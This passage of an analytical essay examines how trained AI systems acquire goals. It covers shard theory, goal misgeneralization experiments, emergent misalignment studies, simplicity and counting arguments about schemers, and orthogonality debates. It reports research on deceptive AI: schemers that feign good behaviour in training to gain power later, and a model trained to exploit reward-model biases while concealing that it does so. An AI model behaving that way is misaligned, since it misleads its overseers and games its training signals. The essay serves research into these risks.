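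*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Turner co-wrote, supports his picture of values more than his order of events. The researchers studied a simulated mouse that had been trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances in each maze were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

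The researchers also found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese. They could often redirect the mouse by changing just one of 32,768 internal numbers, though they couldn't send it everywhere. So this network had at least two goals, and the context affected which one it pursued, much as shard theory describes. But the network had learned about cheese through reward, so the study doesn't test whether reward would attach to a concept the network already had.

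### Does reward select diamonds or something nearby?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used similar mazes to test how often training has to separate a goal from its correlates. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, and scores run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score can therefore produce that mouse.

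Ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless the cheese was away from the corner in at least about 10% of mazes. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only 1% when the misleading correlate was a dish under the cheese. Turner's swaps would be far more frequent than that. Thinking of every correlate that needs a swap is harder. He suggests inspecting which features a diamond activates in the network, then designing scenes where only "diamond" predicts the reward.

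Abdel Sadek and colleagues automated the search with an adversary that selects mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of mazes, every version of this method taught the mouse to seek cheese. In the game with keys, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score poorly. All versions need a correct reward in the mazes that matter, so they would help stop an agent from valuing sapphires, but not glass that the trainers mistake for diamonds.

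What an agent learns to value also depends on which features its network tends to favour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then let them choose between pairs of other objects. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well during training, but shape usually affected the later choices more. An agent trained to seek diamonds could likewise come to value their most noticeable feature instead of the one its trainers care about, unless the training includes objects that have only one of the two.

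### Does the link survive later learning?

Brown and Young then trained most of their agents on a second object. Values from the first stage persisted even when the second object lacked the first object's features. When the two objects shared a feature, its value grew, and the new feature gained less value than it would have alone.

A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose training raises a goal's total value to 4 and divides any increase equally between its colour and its shape:

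| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black cross | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

After the first stage, a black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape. Training adds only 1 to "black" and 1 to "cross", and creates no pressure to reduce "red".

This supports Turner's claim that an established value holds back competing ones. In his story, "diamond" plays the role of the cross, since it is present at every stage. But the same effect would protect "shiny" if the agent came to value it early, because the later diamonds are shiny too. The effect therefore helps the plan only if the trainers get the agent to value the right concept first.

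The agents were small networks in simple mazes, with one run for each training sequence. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted their choices almost as well, so order had a fairly small effect overall. One reader of Turner's story had suspected that order would matter less in very large networks, because each update changes them less.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a related test on a language model. Researchers would train one copy with human feedback on its conduct and then on tasks where only completion is rewarded, train another copy in the opposite order, and compare the two. The paper's theory predicts that a model could start violating its values long before they reverse. For an idealised learner that keeps all its past evidence, reversing a disposition built from 10,000 observations takes about 10,000 contrary ones, but the first violation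 typically comes after about $\sqrt{2\times10{,}000\times\ln 2}$, or 118, decisions.

The maze agents couldn't think about their own training, so experiments on them don't test whether an agent would protect its values. In the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant argues that shard theory describes current language models fairly well but may stop applying as they become more intelligent and reflective. Such systems might become maximizers or start to treat reward itself as the goal.

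Turner also worries about a problem with reflection that resembles de Blanc's ontological crises. An agent that thinks it is a robot may discover that it is a program running on many servers, and it is unclear what wanting to be "near" diamonds would mean to it then.

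## Are misaligned goals limited to simple functions of learned features?

Soares and Wentworth worried that a robot trained on diamonds might come to value glitter or convincing glass instead. Their examples were all things the robot could already detect, which suggests a limit on the misaligned goals that training can produce. But people who believe in such a limit may have any of these claims in mind:

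- A system's goals depend only on features it has.
- Its goals are simple functions of those features.
- Its goals involve only features that mattered in training.

These claims rule out very different numbers of goals. The colour sorter can fill its tray in 1,024 ways. If a goal just divides trays into good and bad ones, there are $2^{1024}$ possible goals, or about $10^{308}$. The sorter's features can express all of them, including the goal of making a tray whose colours encode a prime number. So the claim that its goals depend on its features rules out collecting magnets, but none of these $2^{1024}$ goals. Only 20 of them mention just one slot and one colour, such as a red object in slot 3, so requiring goals to be that simple rules out nearly all of them. If training rewarded red objects equally in every slot, a preference about slot 3 in particular would also be unlikely, and the sorter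 would probably favour red objects in any slot.

Goals depend on existing features almost by definition, unless someone supplies a missing distinction, as the inspector with the lamp does. But reward can first create a feature, as it did in AlphaZero, and then a goal that uses it. A large language model also has so many features that this limit alone offers little reassurance.

### Why people don't want genetic fitness

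A well-known argument that goals depend on concepts comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured people with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those who left many copies of their genes in later generations through their own children or other relatives. A person who wanted fitness for its own sake, and planned well, might have left more copies than one who wanted sweet food and sex. But early humans had no concept of a gene, so no mutation could make them want to spread their genes. Selection could only favour desires for things their brains could represent, such as food, warmth, sex, status and the safety of their children.

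For most of human history, satisfying desires for sex and sweet food tended to increase genetic fitness. Now people can satisfy them without that effect by using contraception and drinking diet soda. Many people understand genetics and still don't want as many descendants as possible, so learning the concept of fitness later didn't make it their goal.

People may have evolved to seek food rather than genetic fitness only partly because they had no concept of fitness. Fitness takes generations to measure, so someone who wanted only fitness would have had trouble learning which actions helped, while hunger gives useful guidance every day. Selection might have favoured hunger even in people who understood genes.

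It is also unclear how well the argument applies to AI. Quintin Pope, who helped develop *shard theory*, has called evolution a bad analogy for AI training. One difference is that genes shape a brain before it has learned anything, while AI training directly changes a network that may already contain many concepts. A language model is trained on text about rewards, scoring and AI training, so it could develop reward itself as a goal. Early humans couldn't have wanted fitness in the same way.

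The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related puzzle about frogs. If nearly all the small black dots in a frog's world are flies, frogs that aim at flies and frogs that aim at black dots catch equally many flies, so selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor treated this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a frog has no precise inner goal for selection to favour, and only has to behave well in the situations it is likely to meet.

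This seems right inside the frog's pond, but not outside it. A frog that can't tell pellets from flies will snap at a black pellet if someone throws it one. The red-magnet belt raised the same problem.

### Would a more intelligent system have simpler goals?

Ngo has set out an argument that very intelligent systems might end up with extremely simple goals, such as filling the universe with copies of one tiny molecular pattern. He offered it as a version of Yudkowsky's views that made sense to him, without endorsing it.

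Intelligent agents find patterns that let them describe the world more compactly. An astronomer who knows the law of gravity doesn't need a separate table of positions for every planet. Agents also have to represent their goals. Ngo doubts there is a sharp line between goals and beliefs, so he expects the same pressure to make goals more compact.

He then asks which goals would be simplest for a superintelligence. A goal is simpler if the agent can score each small region of space separately and add up the results. It can count molecular patterns this way, but not measure justice. Limits also add complexity. For example, "Make as many of these patterns as possible in this room" requires a definition of a room that covers all the odd cases.

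Training might not prevent such a goal. An agent that behaves well only because it expects people to trust it with more power later would behave equally well with almost any long-term goal. Reward therefore wouldn't favour one of these goals over another, and a preference for simplicity could determine which one the agent learns. Ngo compares this to moral philosophers who start with many values and end up wanting only to maximize pleasure.

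However, an AI can compress its goal better without the goal becoming simpler. One critic imagined an AI that has to choose a number from 1 to 10 and wants it to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Once the AI learns what an even number is, it can store the goal more compactly, but it will still choose from the same five numbers.

Another critic pointed out that more intelligent minds also represent more things. A dog's goals seem more complex than a single-celled organism's, and some mathematicians want to prove theorems that most people couldn't state. Greater intelligence might let a mind store each old goal in less space while adding many complicated new ones.

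Ngo accepts that compact knowledge can be slow to use. A park ranger who learns about evolution could in principle work out some facts about animals instead of remembering them, but would be foolish to forget them. Ngo therefore weakened his claim that intelligence compresses everything an agent knows, saying instead that it organises knowledge under a few basic principles.

His best reply to the even-number example is about someone who wants to reach the edge of the Earth. After learning that the Earth is round, this person can keep the same goal only by describing an imaginary flat Earth, with different physics and a conspiracy to fake the photographs. It would be much simpler to decide that the goal had been about going into space, or to the poles. Simplicity could therefore change what an agent does when its goal doesn't fit its new understanding of the world. But this gives no reason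 to expect a goal to change if it can be translated exactly, as the even-number goal can. It also doesn't show that the replacement would be anything like a molecular pattern.

### How much does a complicated goal cost?

In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith estimates how much a network would save by having a simpler goal. He focuses on schemers, AI systems that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Some people expect training to produce schemers because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, while a helpful system needs a more complicated goal.

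A schemer, like an honest model, has to understand honesty, if only to convince its trainers that it is honest, so it has to store the concept whatever its goal is. Even storing the whole concept would take relatively few parameters. If a network with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes a million parameters on average. Since the concept is already there, making honesty a goal might require only a pointer to it.

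Carlsmith illustrates this with an imaginary database of concepts. "Pleasure" is stored at location 15 and "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things, at location 125,355. In binary, the first address takes 4 digits and the second takes 17. Wabi-sabi might need thousands more parameters than pleasure, but its address is only 13 digits longer.

More generally, an agent can give each of $N$ concepts its own address using about

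$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

Even with $2^{50}$ concepts (about a quadrillion), an efficiently encoded pointer to one of them needs at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, choosing the simplest goal over an average one saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

The same arithmetic applies to goals that combine several concepts. A goal that mentions five concepts would need about 250 bits for the pointers, plus some instructions for combining them. If complexity matters only because it uses up parameters, then simplicity hardly limits goals.

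Fifty bits could matter much more if training instead selects a model with a probability that depends on its simplicity, which is how the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger imagines it, according to Carlsmith. If each extra bit halved that probability, as in AIXI's weighting of programs, "pleasure" would be $2^{13}$, or 8,192, times as likely to become the goal as "wabi-sabi". Carlsmith is very uncertain about the size of these differences, and doubts that anyone should rely on the picture of a database.

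Carlsmith also points out that if training selected strongly for simplicity and nothing else mattered, an agent trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen, because hydrogen was the simplest thing to want. He is sceptical, and notes that the usual stories about schemers involve goals more closely connected to training, such as getting gold things.

Perhaps the concepts that matter in training also become the easiest to turn into goals. Carlsmith suggests that "threat" seems simple to people and "hydrogen" doesn't because threats mattered much more to our ancestors. A simplicity bias would then favour goals related to training, including the intended goal, which is usually one of the most prominent things in training.

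### Can we count the possible goals?

Another argument for expecting schemers is that a schemer can earn a high reward with any of a huge number of long-term goals, while a helpful system needs a fairly specific one. So unless there is some reason to think otherwise, training should usually produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope show that similar reasoning gives a false result about arithmetic. There are 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, and their sums can take 19,999 values. Suppose a network learns from 992 examples. The number of ways to answer all the other problems is

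$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

and nearly all of them are hopelessly wrong. By the counting argument, a network that gets all the examples right should still be unable to add other numbers. In practice, such networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

Researchers have deliberately trained networks that are nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. The parameters of these networks are often close to those of networks that work well, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer what training will produce by counting the possible outcomes and treating each as equally likely. They also doubt that a network has a separate place for its goal that training could fill with any goal, partly because, as Millidge argued, such flexibility takes a lot of resources.

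Carlsmith replied with an example. Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know Bob's tastes, it seems reasonable to take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. If we then learn that he recently played golf, even though the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we know that counting gave the wrong answer about his leisure, but we have learned little about where he ate. Similarly, networks learn to add, which shows that training favors some solutions over others, but someone still has to show that it disfavors schemers. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about what training favors would matter more than counting.

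Hubinger's reply was that Belrose and Pope had counted incorrectly. He would weight programs by their length, as AIXI does. Suppose an aligned goal takes 20 bits. A deceptive agent needs 10 bits to have some long-term goal, and another 30 bits determine which one. (These numbers are only illustrative.) Any particular deceptive goal has a weight of $2^{-40}$, a million times less than the aligned goal's $2^{-20}$. But there are $2^{30}$ of them, so their total weight is

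$$2^{30}\times2^{-40}=2^{-10}$$

which is 1,024 times the weight of the aligned goal. Hubinger says this method also correctly predicts that networks won't just memorise, since a simple rule like addition takes far fewer bits than a long list of answers.

The essay's defenders replied that these calculations describe idealised computers, and that there is little reason to think they apply to neural networks. This objection seems serious because nobody has measured the numbers the argument depends on.

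The result also depends on which goals training can produce. Suppose a goal can involve only features that mattered in training, and this leaves 32 of the deceptive goals. Their total weight falls to $2^{-35}$, and the aligned goal becomes about 33,000 times as likely as all 32 combined. We can't determine by counting whether training limits goals this way, so we have to look at what trained systems pursue.

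### The coin at the end of the level

In an early experiment, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents usually still ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin. They avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but pursued the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

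The same paper describes a game in which agents needed keys to open chests. Keys were scarce during training, so picking up every one made sense. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

Both results fit the claim that goals involve features that mattered in training, since reaching the right-hand end always led to reward, and so did picking up keys. Both goals were also simple. The CoinRun result is less informative about whether an agent needs a concept before it can pursue a goal that involves it. The coin was always at the end in training, so the agent didn't need a reliable coin feature. It may have lacked one, or had one that it didn't use when choosing actions.

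Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the problem much less common. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used maze experiments to examine how often two possible goals must require different behavior during training for this to work. But all of these agents learned from scratch in small artificial worlds, so they couldn't draw on many concepts unrelated to their task.

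### Bad code and bad characters

Language models do have a stock of learned features, and training can affect them in less obvious ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money. This is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites misalignment rates from that study of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of character who would write such code without a good reason.

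Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for that character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on text similar to the model's original training data, then checked which of its 2.1 million features became more active after the model was trained on bad advice. A feature they called "toxic persona" had an especially strong effect. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better.

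Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains far less information than thousands of written examples. They suggest that it may have been enough because the model already had a representation of misaligned behaviour. This supports the claim that unintended goals use existing features.

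Training may also weaken a feature that was suppressing misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that an "assistant persona" feature lost more activity than any other. Restoring it reduced the misalignment score to below 1%.

Nadaf tested more directly whether the effect depends on something the model had before the harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B process the same answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Since only the description changed, the difference reflected the described speaker. He repeated this for four subjects and found that the differences overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

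He then removed those directions from the model's activity throughout training on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without any harmful training, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

This is strong evidence that the model's existing representation of a reckless speaker was involved. However, removing the directions stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour as well as from spreading it to other topics. Nadaf tested only one model, which had already been trained as an assistant, so his results don't show when the directions first formed.

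### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Several studies from 2026 confirm that narrow training can have broad effects but question how general those effects are. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that models don't simply switch to an evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each test question was to the training examples. The less similar a question was, the less harmful the answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. When they instead told a model to act evil, they found no consistent relationship.

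Training examples also caused less misalignment when they were written as code than when the same content was written as advice, with an average drop of 52.5%. No single direction for misalignment worked in every case. In one model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing the direction found in that model reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

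Li and colleagues dispute that the misalignment is a simple function of one "evil" feature. Their results still support the idea that it depends on features the model already had, since they could predict where it would appear by examining the model before the harmful training. The results also fit the claim that training mainly matters where its examples are relevant, though "relevant" here means close in the model's representations rather than on the same topic.

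Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's earlier activity partly predicts its later answers, explaining between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried taught a model the bad advice equally well while leaving its general behaviour clearly better. Training on real chemistry answers from an online forum caused some broad misalignment even when they used only the most upvoted answers, although the most downvoted ones caused more. The misalignment from upvoted answers is hard to explain if the only cause is that the model infers a malicious author.

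Some apparent effects come from superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

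Apparent cures can also hide misalignment without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which links misalignment to training a model against its own beliefs, describes earlier work that added good data during or after the harmful training. General tests then failed to detect the problem, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their harmful training.

Models also differ greatly in how strongly they react. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour. If a behaviour occurred in a fraction $r$ of answers before training and $r'$ afterwards, they scored the change as

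$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Larger models weren't consistently better or worse. The near-zero result may be partly due to the training method, which changed the attention components in only 16 of that model's 64 layers. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score.

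Models with the same overall rate of misalignment could behave quite differently. Among pairs with identical rates on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions across the eight models, but still increased discrimination by 0.18. If each model had acquired the same simple goal, we would expect their behaviour to be more alike.

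It isn't clear that most of these models acquired any goal. Armstrong's test is whether a system reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, but nearly all of this research scores answers to separate questions. A model that recommends a crime when someone says they need money isn't necessarily working toward anything. Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence about which features training strengthens than about which long-term goals it creates.

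### A goal taught in two stages

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to creating a definite goal in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They wanted a model with a secret aim so that they could test whether other researchers would find it. The aim was to get high ratings from reward models, the learned systems developers use to score chatbots' responses during training, even when the result was worse for the user.

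Researchers first trained a model on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, even though it had only been trained on descriptions of them.

The model had apparently connected its behaviour to the general idea of what reward models score highly, since learning 47 separate habits would not explain why it also picked up those five. This supports the claim that goals use concepts a system already has, and here the researchers had deliberately taught the model the concept first. The goal is also simple by Carlsmith's reckoning, because one pointer to that idea replaces pointers to dozens of odd preferences, though someone without the concept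 would see only an arbitrary list.

The five untrained biases show that the claim about features that mattered in training needs careful wording. None of them had affected the reward in the second stage, so under a strict version of the claim, the model should have ignored them. But "what reward models like" had mattered in every example, and learning it led the model to show these five biases too. Someone who listed only the rewarded behaviours wouldn't have expected them, just as someone who saw only insecure code wouldn't have expected advice about violence.

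Four teams then tried to find the hidden aim. The three that succeeded could examine the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it.

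## Does the dependence on concepts refute the independence of intelligence and goals?

The model that learned to seek high scores from reward models first had to learn what those models score highly. If goals generally depend on concepts in this way, intelligence and goals can't be completely independent, because more intelligent systems usually have more concepts. Whether that refutes the orthogonality thesis depends on how the thesis is stated, and on whether the effort of acquiring a concept counts as part of the effort of achieving the goal.

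### The argument from payment

Yudkowsky supports strong orthogonality with a story about aliens who pay people for every paperclip. The people would need to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces a lot. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same two problems, and the solutions don't depend on the motive. The people could also keep planning sensibly about everything else. They would still grow food, and they would do research if it led to better factories.

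The argument doesn't cover goals so hard that nobody could work out which actions would help, such as making a hash of the whole universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible.

Payment wouldn't get a mind to pursue a goal it has no concept of, as with the colour sorter and magnets. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of a worm with 302 neurons. The worm seems to have the goal of avoiding places that are too hot or too cold, but it has no concept of a job, so it can't want one, even if it's offered extra food for getting hired. The argument from payment is therefore strong only for goals that the paid mind understands or could learn to understand.

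### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor rejects both strong orthogonality and the opposite view, which she calls diagonality, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Her alternative, the obliqueness thesis, holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without leading every agent to the same ones. She doubts that minds divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and goals that thought doesn't change. If 90 degrees represents complete independence, she roughly guesses that the true angle is 3 degrees, and one reader guessed 60, though she admits it's unclear what the number would measure.

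Two of Taylor's arguments are about concepts. In the first, she observes that more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies. People state goals in an ontology, so if intelligence changes the ontology, it is likely to change the goals too. Taylor finds de Blanc's procedure for translating a goal from one model to another unsatisfying. Ideally, the new ontology would agree with the old one and add detail, but she thinks the major changes in physics weren't like that. They were more like discovering that a house has extra rooms and that the doors connect them differently, so any match between the old plan and the new one has to distort something. An agent could look for the match with the least distortion, but Taylor regards how to measure distortion as a preference, which rationality alone doesn't settle.

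This argument is convincing for only some goals. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem suggests that a goal that depends only on the temperature of a gas can survive a change of physics, but a goal about pleasing a ghost can't. The thesis doesn't rule out such changes. Bostrom noted in 2012 that an agent might transpose its goal into a new ontology.

Taylor's other argument is that a goal takes less to specify if it reuses parts of the mind that holds it. She reads strong orthogonality as implying something like

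$$L(\text{agent})\approx L(\text{intelligence})+L(\text{goal})+\text{constant}$$

where $L$ is the length of the shortest program that does the job. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a mind takes a million bits to write down and that "find elegant proofs" takes 3,000 bits to define from scratch. The formula gives 1,003,000 bits. But if the mind already uses a sense of mathematical elegance in its own reasoning, the goal might need only 50 more bits, for a total of 1,000,050. A goal that has nothing to do with how the mind works would still cost the full 3,000. Some pairings of minds and goals are therefore more natural than others.

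The saving is real, but it doesn't obviously count against the argument from payment. A mind that could work out how to find elegant proofs for money would also need those 3,000 bits, or some equivalent, to recognise one. Taylor's formula counts the bits as part of the goal, while Yudkowsky's comparison counts them for both the mind that wants money and the mind that wants the proofs, so they cancel out. Taylor's argument is much stronger as a prediction about which goals are likely to arise, which is also what the simplicity arguments were about.

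### What counts as a paperclip?

Taylor largely accepts the story about the aliens but thinks it supports her side. The story replaces a strange desire (wanting paperclips) with a strange belief (that aliens will pay for them), and the swap works because different mixtures of beliefs and desires can produce the same choices. If one person puts the odds of rain at half what another does, but cares twice as much about what happens if it rains, they will make the same decisions about umbrellas. AIXI-atomic was a similar case, since believing only in fundamental carbon led to the same actions as caring only about it.

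But beliefs change as people become more intelligent. A smarter person would revise their opinion of what the aliens will reward, and would eventually have to decide what counts as a paperclip. Taylor expects that decision to depend partly on the person's starting assumptions and partly on reflection. If the wish for paperclips works like a belief about the aliens, it should change in the same way.

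Suppose someone learns to make a perfect paperclip a thousandth of the usual length. The steel in one ordinary paperclip would make a billion of these, but they would be far too small to hold paper. A person working for the aliens can send them one and see whether they pay for it. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can't check this way unless its designers gave it someone to ask.

Yudkowsky says explicitly that his strong orthogonality thesis sets aside only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve the goal, so any special difficulty in continuing to pursue a goal would count against it. Deciding whether tiny paperclips count as paperclips may be such a difficulty, but it needn't make the agent any less capable. Whether the agent accepted or rejected them, it would be very good at making whatever it had settled on. Taylor's reply therefore gives much stronger reason to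 doubt that the goal will stay the same than to doubt that a highly intelligent agent could pursue it.

### Would a strange goal be a handicap?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, another essay from 2026, takes the argument further than Taylor does. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist, but argues that training and competition would not plausibly produce one. The agent would have to keep translating between its best physics and the human concept of a paperclip, and agents that don't have to do this might outcompete it. The essay expects the winners to be agents that value intelligence itself.

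How much this matters depends on how large the burden is and how long the agents compete. If translation reduces an agent's growth factor by 0.1% in each round, a rival that starts at the same size without this burden will be 2.7 times as large after 1,000 rounds, and about 22,000 times as large after 10,000. An agent that has already eliminated its rivals would lose only the 0.1%. The essay accepts that an early winner might lock in a stupid goal, but argues that keeping control would still require a lot of intelligence. Nobody has measured how much translation slows an agent, and the effect could be tiny for one that has to understand people and the objects they use anyway.

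One critic replied that none of this contradicts even strong orthogonality, which is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. Competition obviously makes some goals more likely than others. The reply seems right about Yudkowsky's wording, but many people cite the thesis to predict what goals real systems will have, and the essay's question is relevant to that.

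### What survives?

One reader of Taylor's argument thought that weak orthogonality is compatible with it. For any coherent goal stated in an ontology that closely matches reality, the reader expected some path of learning to lead to an arbitrarily intelligent agent with that goal. This seems plausible, and Taylor mostly criticizes the strong form. But the reply doesn't cover goals that make sense only in a mistaken ontology, such as pleasing the ghost. A very intelligent agent with that goal would have to reinterpret it, give it up or stay wrong about ghosts.

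Another reader asked why an agent's goals have to be achievable, since people often want things they have no way of getting. Armstrong makes a similar point with the goal of disproving a basic rule of logic. An agent could have this goal, and would soon realise that it amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. Taylor answered that she meant goals an agent lacks the concepts to represent. An animal whose brain is too simple for social life probably won't have social values, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't love elegant proofs. A person can want to cure every disease, even with no way of doing it, because they know what success would be, whereas the worm can't represent having a job.

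*Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* claims that the worm refutes orthogonality outright. A commenter replied that the difficulty of achieving a goal should include the difficulty of representing it, so the worm refutes only a naive version of the thesis. This is a fair reading, because working out how to get a job requires some representation of a job. But it makes the thesis more modest than it often sounds. On this reading, an agent that can work out how to achieve something could also want it, but whether a particular intelligent system has that ability remains open.

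The essay also argues that superintelligence wouldn't remove the limit, because an agent is always smaller than the world that contains it, so some concepts will be too large to fit in its model. That is true, but Armstrong had already excluded goals that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. The agent doesn't need to hold all the smaller concepts at once. With a billion bits of spare memory, it might learn any one concept that fits in that space, provided that it can get the evidence and has some reason to look.

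The ability to learn concepts therefore restores much of the independence between intelligence and goals. It also brings back Taylor's problem, because continued learning changes the ontology in which the agent's goal makes sense.

### Frozen, learning and retrained systems

Three claims often go by the name of orthogonality, and each needs something different to be true:

| Claim | Frozen system | System that learns in use | Retrained system |
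|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: some such agent could have the goal | Designers could build in both the concept and the goal | Some design could keep the goal, or translate it acceptably, as the ontology changes | Some combination of data and rewards would produce the goal |
| Strong: wanting something is no harder than doing it for pay | Both agents need the same concepts | Translating the goal is no harder without a paymaster to consult | The finished agent needs no extra complexity, however hard the training was |
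| Redirection: this particular system could take on the goal | It already has the features, and someone can connect them to its choices | It can also form missing concepts and has a reason to do so | Its inputs contain the distinction, and training makes it matter to its choices |

The colour sorter is a counterexample only to the claim about redirection. To refute the weak claim, a critic would have to show that no possible design would work. According to Armstrong, this would imply that a human society with huge resources and a million years to try would fail to build an efficient agent with the goal, and that no pattern of rewards could train one. These implications are extremely implausible for a goal about magnets, but less so for a goal that nobody can define.

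In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, Ngo argues that people should judge, for each way of making a system, whether its goals and abilities can vary independently. A simple game-playing program that searches through possible moves and scores the outcomes is one case where they can, since reversing the sign of every score makes the program very good at losing. This works partly because losing uses the same concepts as winning. Reversing the scores wouldn't be enough for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because its designers built in many rules of thumb to guide the search toward good moves, and those would need changing too.

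Ordinary machine learning fits the claim less well. A system trained only on a very simple task will never become intelligent, and a system trained on too little data can't acquire some goals at all. The claim is more plausible for a model that first learns from a huge body of text and then gets its goals from a second stage of training. Ngo calls it an open empirical question how much the first stage shapes the model's goals and how much the second improves its abilities. Millidge's point applies here too, since keeping every goal available uses resources that a specialised system could save.

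### Which risk arguments need arbitrary goals?

*A tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the claim that unfriendly AI is possible and then write as if they had shown it to be likely, or almost certain. In one informal poll by its author, 14 of 16 people said the orthogonality thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. The polls were tiny, and the wording mattered. In another version, 10 of 13 people chose answers about what is theoretically possible.

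The argument that depends most on AIs being able to have arbitrary goals is that nearly all possible goals would be bad for people, so a superintelligence will almost certainly have a bad one. This treats the AI's goal as a random draw. If training can produce only goals built from a system's concepts, and heavily favours some of those goals, the argument is much weaker. The researcher Ben Garfinkel compared it to observing that almost all ways of putting together a car leave out the steering wheel, which tells us very little about the cars people build. A defender of the argument replied that the range of possibilities is still a reasonable guide for someone who knows nothing about how AI will be built, but by late 2026 people know a good deal about that.

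The forecast that a superintelligence will pursue paperclips forever also rests on strong assumptions. The goal has to arise, survive every change of ontology and withstand any competition. Obliqueness is a serious challenge to this forecast, though an agent whose goal drifted from paperclips to some other kind of wire would be no safer for people.

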